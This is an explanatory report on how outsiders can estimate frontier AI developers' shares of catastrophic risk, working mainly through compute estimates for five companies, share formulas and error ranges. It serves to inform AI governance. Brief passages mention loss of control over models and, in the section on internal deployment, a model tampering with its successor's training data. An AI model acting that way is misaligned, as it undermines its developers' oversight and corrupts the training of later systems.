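# What Outsiders Can Know About AI Developers' Shares of Catastrophic Risk

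## What a risk share is and which facts it needs

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and many people in the field, including some who run those companies, think such models could cause a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes typical scenarios: someone uses a model to make a new biological weapon or disable a power grid, or people lose control of the model itself. A developer's *risk share* is the fraction of the total risk of such a catastrophe that comes from that developer. A company with a risk share of 30% accounts for three tenths of the total risk, whether that total is large or small, which is different from having a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

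Nobody can observe a risk share directly, so people have to estimate it from other facts, such as how many chips a company runs, how capable its best model is, or how often its systems have gone wrong. These facts are called *inputs*, and the companies hold most of them.

### Compute, frontier models and internal deployment

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During *training*, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers little by little until the model performs well. *Inference* comes afterwards, when someone gives the model a task and computers calculate its answer. Both use *compute*, or computing power, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of operations in training is a common measure of a model's size.

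Developers use compute for much more than training the models they sell. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Even within research, the training run that produces a finished model can be the smaller part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Compute used after training also affects what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe large gains on hard problems from letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. The law mostly doesn't account for these other uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that every one counts training compute and none attaches a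 duty to inference.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its day, but definitions differ on which models qualify. California's law SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of computing power and puts extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes by performance instead and includes any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer may stay under the legal threshold and still reach frontier performance, for instance by fine-tuning an existing smaller model or using a lot of computing power for inference.

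*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the term only to systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that limit. It counts any model that does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is better for risk shares, because a model that can tamper with its successor's training data can do so whether or not the public can also use it.

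### The formula

Suppose there are n developers, and let r_i be the contribution of developer i to the total risk. Its share is

s_i = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_n)

The contributions can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for everyone. If every r is wrong by the same factor, the factor cancels and the shares are still correct. This helps because absolute risk is very hard to quantify. Catastrophes are rare, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) points out that there is little empirical evidence on which to base a probability. The cancellation also makes stand-ins like compute tempting. A company's share of compute equals its share of risk if each unit of compute carries the same risk at every company. If one company has much better safeguards than another, the factor differs between them and no longer cancels.

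The formula's denominator contains everyone's contribution, so nobody can calculate one developer's share from facts about that developer alone. Suppose there are four developers. Outsiders know that A contributes 4 units, B 3 and C 2, but D is secretive, and they know only that it contributes between 1 and 11. The total is then between 10 and 20, and D's share could be anything from 10% to 55%. The other shares also become uncertain, although A, B and C have hidden nothing. A's share could be anything from 20% to 40%, B's from 15% to 30% and C's from 10% to 20%. Outsiders can still compare the three open companies with one another. For example, A contributes a third more than B, whatever D contributes.

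Bank regulators already do a calculation of this form. To identify banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system, they divide each bank's amount on an indicator by the total for all banks in the sample, under the rules of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Banks must report the figures, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* (2025) publishes the denominators. For example, total exposures at the end of 2024 were 112,282 billion euros, so a bank with about 1,123 billion had one per cent of that indicator. The committee warns that when one bank corrects its data, the scores of all the others change. AI has no such compulsory reporting and no official denominator.

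There is no agreed list of whose contributions to include in the total. Epoch AI's compute estimates cover five developers, none of them Chinese: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. A share calculated over those five is a share of their joint contribution, so it overstates each company's share of the world's risk to the extent that others contribute.

### Why anyone wants the shares

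The most concrete demand for risk shares comes from liability. Friedman proposes that when one AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the others should cover the remainder in proportion to their riskiness, which a formula could approximate from compute, parameter count (the size of a model) and revenue from AI products. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) borrows a model from the American Superfund law on polluted sites, in which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the facts. Insurers would need something similar to set premiums. The insurer could be a mutual in which frontier developers insure one another, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes, or the government as insurer of last resort, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises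 as a possibility. Regulators might use shares to decide whom to watch most closely. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a category of "systemically important" AI institutions, like the one used for banks. Some people simply want to know how much to blame each developer.

### The candidate measures

Since nobody has r_i itself, each measure puts something else in its place.

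*Share of compute* is based on the computing power that each developer has or uses. The observer has to choose which compute to count (the largest training run, all research, or everything including serving customers), and the choice can change the shares.

*Share based on the most capable model* is calculated from each developer's best model, whether or not the public can use it. One possible yardstick is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. To convert a test score like this into an amount of risk, someone has to decide whether a model that manages twenty-hour tasks is twice as dangerous as one that manages ten-hour tasks, ten times as dangerous, or no more dangerous.

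*Share based on internal deployment* measures how much work a developer's models do inside the company and how freely they act. The rationale is that a model with access to training pipelines and security systems can do harm that a chatbot cannot.

*Share based on reach* counts users and usage. It suits accidents better than deliberate misuse, because Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad medical advice to grow with the number of users, whereas a single user is enough to build a weapon with a model's help.

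*Share based on incidents* counts past failures, perhaps giving more weight to serious ones. It is the only measure here based on actual failures, but the count also depends on how hard each company looks for them and how much it reports.

These can also be combined in one score. For each internally deployed model, Mehta multiplies effective training compute by a factor for autonomy and a factor for reach, both between 0 and 1. A powerful model in a sealed environment would then score nearly zero, so Mehta adds a small minimum for reach, because a company can quickly connect such a model to other systems. A score of this kind can't be calculated if any of its inputs is missing.

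*Marginal measures* are instead based on how much total risk would fall if the developer were absent. The result can be far from an equal split. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another objected with a case of three developers and an independent 80% for each. If 80% is each one's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and it is still 96% without one of them. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, and the three together account for less than a tenth of the risk. But if a particular harm requires two companies' models in combination, removing either company removes all of the risk of that harm, so the two marginal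 contributions add up to twice the total.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, corrects the sum by averaging the risk each developer adds over every possible order of arrival. If the three developers enter an empty world one at a time, the first adds 80 points of risk, the second 16 and the third 3.2. Each developer's average is about 33.1 points, and the three averages add up to exactly 99.2. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) divides a portfolio's financial risk among its sources in this way. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) also divides each agent's Shapley value by the sum of all the agents' values, which gives a share as defined by the formula above.

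The Shapley value's appeal is partly mathematical. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which divides a group's blame among its members, relies on a proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the portions add up to the total, members who contribute equally get equal portions, and a member's portion does not shrink when their contributions to every group rise.

However, the calculation needs the total risk for every possible group of developers. Five developers can form 31 groups, not counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,023, but only one of those groups matches the real world. Even the simple marginal measure requires imagining the world without each developer in turn and guessing whether rivals would take over the absent company's customers, staff and chips. The result also depends on the starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal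 Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains their rivals' models.

| Measure | What stands in for r_i | Inputs needed for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power over some period | Number and type of chips; how much of the parent company's fleet the AI lab uses; split between research, training and inference |
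| Most capable model | Ability of the best model, released or not | Which unreleased models exist; comparable test results; a rule that turns scores into risk |
| Internal deployment | Work that models do inside the company | Tasks; autonomy; human review; access to sensitive systems; amount of internal inference |
| Reach | Exposure of people and systems | Users; volume of use; what the model can act on |
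| Incidents | Failures so far, perhaps by severity | Incident records; severity; how hard the company looks and how much it reports |
| Marginal | Fall in total risk if the developer were absent | Total risk now; total risk without the developer; how rivals would react |
| Shapley value | That fall, averaged over all orders of arrival | Total risk for every possible group of developers |

### Who is looking

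Some *observers* have more of these inputs than others. The public has what companies publish, what journalists and researchers uncover, and the released models.

An *admitted evaluator* is an outside body to which a developer grants inside access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public facts. Each company could refuse the terms, leave silently before it approved any disclosure, and redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, which is understandable in a pilot that depended on goodwill, but a risk share is itself a comparison between companies. More such access may follow from a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino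 (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A *regulator* can demand information by law, including some that the public never sees. It can demand only the facts specified in the law, and only from companies in its jurisdiction, so it may know a lot about some terms in the denominator and nothing about others.

### Four conditions of an input

For a given observer, an input is in one of four conditions.

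A fact may be *disclosed and checkable*. When a developer publishes test results for a model it also sells, anyone with the money and skill can rerun the tests.

A fact may be *disclosed but uncheckable*. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from one internal model. This figure is directly relevant to internal deployment, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no external party can check its reports. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to address this problem. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception, but the top two levels are not yet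 feasible.

It may be *estimable from traces*. Few developers publish their compute, but chips cost money, draw power and sit in large buildings, and Epoch AI uses such evidence to make estimates with wide ranges. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, is an unusually good trace. Citing the filing, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 were $9.7 billion for research and development and $2.4 billion for serving customers. So about 80% of the combined spending went to research and development. Converting these dollar figures into numbers of chips requires assumptions about prices.

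A fact may also be *unknown*. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report what proportion of their internal inference goes to the models that do sensitive work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use lacks the public signals that come with a release, so outsiders have little to estimate this proportion from.

Different observers can know different amounts about the same fact. The public may know nothing about the number of model runs inside a company, while a regulator has a figure it cannot verify and an evaluator with access to the logs could count the runs. Even when one developer's contribution is unknown, the other developers' shares still have upper limits, because a contribution cannot be negative. In the example with four developers, A's share is largest if D contributes nothing, so it can be at most 4/9, or 44%. If D's contribution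 has no upper limit, the only lower limit on A's share is zero.

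## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

Outsiders can find more evidence about a developer's compute than about any other input, partly because many of the companies that make, sell and house the chips publish financial accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combines this evidence to estimate how much computing capacity five American developers had at the end of 2025.

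The estimates measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's H100 is a common AI chip with a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise but quick to process. A faster chip counts as more than one H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

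The unit measures what chips could do at full speed, regardless of how much they are used. It also misses some differences between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer with the newest chips may therefore be able to run more AI agents than you would estimate from its H100e figure.

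### OpenAI: from electricity to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

The 1.9 GW needs some correction before anyone can convert it into chips. OpenAI seems to have rounded it to one decimal place, so the true value may be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or the power of the whole building with its cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, because companies usually quote that figure and because the other reading implies a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100e. After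 also allowing for some error in OpenAI's own total, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% chance that the true value is between 1,441 and 2,291 MW (a 90% interval).

The amount of compute this power supports depends on the age of the chips. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore provides about 690 H100e with H100s or about 1,210 H100e with GB200s.

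OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added in a given year resemble those Nvidia was selling shortly before. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to the first chip and 40 MW to the second. The estimate also depends on the delay between sale and use, which Epoch AI assumes is between about six weeks and six months. Nvidia started selling the generation that includes the GB200 only around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means fewer of these efficient new chips in OpenAI's fleet a year later.

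A computer repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain number at random from its range. The median result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Outsiders can check the estimate from power against a developer's reported spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the rental price of chips. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), 6% below the estimate from power. The agreement is reassuring because the reported bills and the disclosed power are separate evidence. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. It is hard to infer capacity on 31 December from an annual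 bill when the fleet roughly quadruples within the year.

### Anthropic: a rival's estimate

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure. OpenAI estimated in a leaked memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. This is the best available number, but OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Epoch AI treats the number as less certain than OpenAI's disclosure about itself and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

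Anthropic's fleet also combines Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e, compared with about 977 for the others, and the model assumes that Trainium2 uses about half the power. The resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The mix of chips affects the estimate less than the power figure does. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

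Reported spending conflicts with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, but the memo implies it had about 74% of OpenAI's power. If capacity had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the lower end of the interval. Epoch AI offers possible explanations: most of Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less efficient per watt, or the two figures may use different accounting.

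Evidence from data centres favours the higher figure. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and another Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000, probably serves Anthropic too. If so, a total of 730,000 would leave only about 60,000 for all the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports newer figures from Anthropic's share-listing filing of October 2026. It puts the cost of compute and infrastructure at $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the whole year is correct and covers the same costs, the second half cost about $4.5 billion, almost twice as much. This fits the explanation that growth came late.

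The filing also allows a rough estimate that doesn't use the memo. The $8.945 billion in the headline covers the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13.4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's cloud contracts at the end of 2025 cost $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e per hour. At those prices, $13.4 billion a year pays for 1.0 to 1.3 million H100e, a range that includes the estimate of 1.19 million. However, the prices come from another company's contracts, and the expense may cover more than chips.

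News reports of the filing differ on what counts as compute. Kahn's figures for the same half-year add up to $12.1 billion, about $3.2 billion more than EconoTimes's total. Kahn's figures may include other costs, such as staff. If so, the 80% they imply for research is not a share of compute.

The investment analysts 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's announced deals and got about 2 GW of capacity at the beginning of 2026. At the average efficiency in Epoch AI's model, 2 GW would be 1.73 million H100e, as much as OpenAI had. But 22V Research says its timing could be imprecise, and announced capacity may not be running yet. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had much more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

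### Google, Meta and SpaceX: dividing a parent company's chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of much larger companies. Outsiders can estimate the parent company's stock of chips fairly well, mostly from the revenue that chip makers report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this method, but the revenue includes chips that aren't running yet. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation takes further weeks or months. When sales grow quickly, a large share of the chips sold may not yet be running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, but only about 12 million if it was two.

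Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. DeepMind's portion is harder to estimate. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but did not make clear whether that meant half of the power, money or computing speed. DeepMind also accounts for some of the cloud half, because it includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. The average is 46%, which gives an estimate for DeepMind of 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

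The evidence for these percentages is indirect and partly contradictory. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. Including the compute used to run Gemini for consumers could bring DeepMind's share to more than half. If Google Cloud takes the other half, nothing is left for Google's advertising, search and other systems, so at least one figure is probably wrong or measures something different.

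Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had about 1.7 million running, but it also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI assigns about 52% to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls this choice "vibe-sy". The evidence includes an analyst firm's model, off-hand remarks on a podcast and Meta's statement that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business. Including a small amount of rented capacity, Epoch AI's estimate for the lab is 996,000 H100e (606,000 to 1.64 million).

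Counting chips more carefully would not help much with either company. The upper end of the interval for Google's whole fleet is only 1.4 times the lower end, but for DeepMind's portion it is more than twice the lower end.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is also part of a larger company, but at the end of 2025 it was probably the only user of its parent's AI data centres. Most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose chip counts are known from company statements. The main doubt is whether a second group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 had started running by 31 December. Epoch AI, which also uses satellite images, estimates a one-in-three chance that any of them had.

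| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Upper end ÷ lower end | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Meaning of the power figure; age of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's internal division of chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's leaked estimate |
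| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's internal division of chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Whether new chips were running yet |

In its announcement of the project, Epoch AI estimated SpaceXAI's compute at 615,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The project's documentation gives slightly different figures.

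Suppliers sometimes disclose what a developer has not. SpaceX rents part of its data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's share-listing filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Nvidia reported meaningful revenue from "one AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. But these disclosures leave gaps. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. Those figures would help outsiders work out which chips it rents.

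All of these estimates also go out of date quickly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2026, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available even after renting capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill had by then risen from about $3.3 billion to $5.6 billion. The five developers may rank differently in December 2026 than they did in December 2025.

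### Whose compute is a cloud partner's server?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They still clearly control most of these chips, because they rent them and decide what to run. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the developers' models on their own cloud services. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the server could count as Anthropic's compute, as Amazon's, or as both.

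Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales of their models through cloud companies. Anthropic pays for the computing, books all the revenue and then pays the cloud company a portion. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so its figure for Anthropic includes the compute used for these sales and its figure for OpenAI probably does not.

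Counting cloud partners' servers for Anthropic but not for OpenAI makes the two developers look closer than they would under a single rule. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI models might add as much as about 25% to OpenAI's total, while partners' servers make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's. On the published medians, OpenAI has 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. If both totals leave out partners' servers, the ratio rises to about 1.6. If both include them, it could be as high as 1.8. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the upper bound on Microsoft's addition to OpenAI's total at 50%, which would raise the ratio further.

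The better rule depends on what the compute estimate is meant to measure. Partners' servers should count toward how widely people use a developer's models, but not toward how fast it can build stronger ones, because the developer may not be able to move those servers from serving customers to research. The choice may matter more in the future. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models came through cloud partners. Strauss and O'Reilly, citing the 2026 filing, report that the cloud companies' marketplaces bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

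### Research, final training runs and users

Developers can switch the same chips between serving customers and training new models, so total capacity doesn't show how much compute goes to building stronger models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users in 2025, which puts about 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in R&D.

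For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI takes R&D compute spending of $4.1 billion from press reports. It infers another $2.7 billion for serving users from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Research therefore accounted for about 60% of compute spending. If the chips were divided in the same way, Anthropic used about 710,000 H100e for research, and OpenAI used about 1.3 times as much, compared with nearly 1.5 times as much in total compute.

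Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 but only about $500 million, or 9.6%, on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, and work such as generating artificial training data. Companies also train models they never release.

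OpenAI might have been an exception, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, soon provided a comparison. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in the listing documents. MiniMax had spent $141 million over four quarters and Z.ai $216 million. Both also publish most of their models, which makes it easier to estimate the cost of their final runs. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models that it released about a quarter later and converted the models' training compute into dollars:

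cost = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million.

By this method, final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Like OpenAI, both companies spent most of their R&D compute budget on other work, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of theirs.

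The exact percentages are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's figure to about 12%, but that is too low because the spending total still includes research on them. Z.ai's disclosed total covers computing services it bought but excludes any hardware it owns.

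These percentages also measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. To estimate a company's R&D compute spending from the cost of its final runs alone, an outsider would have to multiply that cost by about ten for OpenAI but by between four and five for MiniMax.

### The training compute of a single model

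Outsiders often know more about a developer's total computing hardware than about the training of any one of its famous models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list describes training compute as directly reported for only one model, Inflection-2. Epoch AI had too little evidence to decide whether another 22 models belonged on the list. In May 2026 it still had limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025.

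The most reliable estimates come from a model's design. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). If the developer keeps the design secret, outsiders who know which chips it used, how many and for how long can multiply the number of chips by training time, rated speed per chip and utilisation (the fraction of that speed achieved). Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute this way.

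An estimate of compute based on a rough training cost is even less precise than the cost itself. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

When even a price is missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks.

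Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were secret. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The error could be larger for the newest closed models. Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones.

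The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 either, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

Some estimates also depend on earlier estimates. Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by assuming that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute had been estimated from benchmark scores.

Using compute estimates based on benchmark scores to predict how capable or dangerous a model is would be circular. Suppose two companies release models with identical scores, but one has better algorithms and needed only half the compute. The benchmark method gives both models the same compute because it uses only the scores. If these estimates then seem to predict capability well, that is partly because they were derived from capability scores. A risk measure that combines benchmark scores with compute inferred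 from them counts the scores twice.

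## How errors in compute estimates carry into a share

Dividing each of Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 by the sum of all five turns them into shares. In thousands of H100e, OpenAI's share is

1,743 / (1,743 + 1,583 + 1,190 + 996 + 615) = 28.4%

The last four numbers in the sum are for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, in that order. Replacing SpaceXAI's 615 with the 635 in the project's documentation lowers OpenAI's share by about a tenth of a percentage point. If a unit of compute carries the same risk at every company, OpenAI's share of the five companies' combined risk is also 28.4%.

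### The widest range

OpenAI's share is smallest if its own compute is at the bottom of its 90% interval and everyone else's is at the top:

1,251 / (1,251 + 2,549 + 1,717 + 1,638 + 700) = 15.9%

It is largest in the opposite case:

2,185 / (2,185 + 1,008 + 842 + 606 + 551) = 42.1%

These bounds hold only if all five intervals contain the true values. Each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of many simulated estimates, so each true value has about one chance in ten of lying outside its interval. If the five errors are independent, the chance that all five intervals contain the true values is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that the simulations involve some guesswork.

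Even so, the true share is very unlikely to be near either bound, because all five estimates would need large errors that push the share in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that OpenAI's compute is at or below the bottom of its interval while the other four developers' compute is at or above the top of theirs is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million.

### The range if errors are independent

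A narrower range comes from asking how large the combined error is likely to be. Logarithms make this easier, because they turn multiplying by an error factor into adding a number. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the logarithm of developer i's compute. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

σ_i = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) / 3.29

This gives 0.170 for OpenAI, 0.282 for DeepMind, 0.217 for Anthropic, 0.302 for Meta and 0.073 for SpaceXAI.

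If OpenAI's compute is 10% higher than estimated, its share rises by only about 7%, because the total rises too. In general, a small error in a developer's own compute changes its share s by (1 − s) times as much. An error in a rival's compute moves the share in the opposite direction, by the rival's share times as much. Independent errors combine as squares, so with OpenAI as developer 1,

σ² = (1 − s_1)²σ_1² + s_2²σ_2² + s_3²σ_3² + s_4²σ_4² + s_5²σ_5²

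The result is σ = 0.156. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, or a factor of about 1.29. Dividing and multiplying 28.4% by 1.29 gives a range of about 22% to 37%. The range is approximate, partly because OpenAI's interval extends further below its median than above it.

| Developer | Share at the medians | 90% range, independent errors | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 22–37% | 15.9–42.1% |
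| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 18–37% | 13.9–44.0% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 14–27% | 10.6–33.5% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 10–25% | 7.8–31.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 8–12% | 6.4–15.9% |

Outsiders know SpaceXAI's compute most precisely, with the top of its interval only 1.27 times the bottom. But the upper bound on its share is 2.5 times the lower bound, almost entirely because of uncertainty about the other four developers' compute. Similarly, if OpenAI published an exact figure of 1.743 million H100e, the 90% range for its share would still be about 24% to 33% because the other developers' compute would remain uncertain.

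It is fair to treat the errors in two estimates as independent when the estimates rest on separate evidence. SpaceXAI's figure comes mostly from chip counts at two sites, and DeepMind's depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be related. Other estimates share inputs. Epoch AI takes the power figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic from OpenAI, applies its estimate of OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips to Anthropic, and uses OpenAI's research compute as a rough guide to DeepMind's. An error that raises two developers' estimates together partly cancels when the two are compared.

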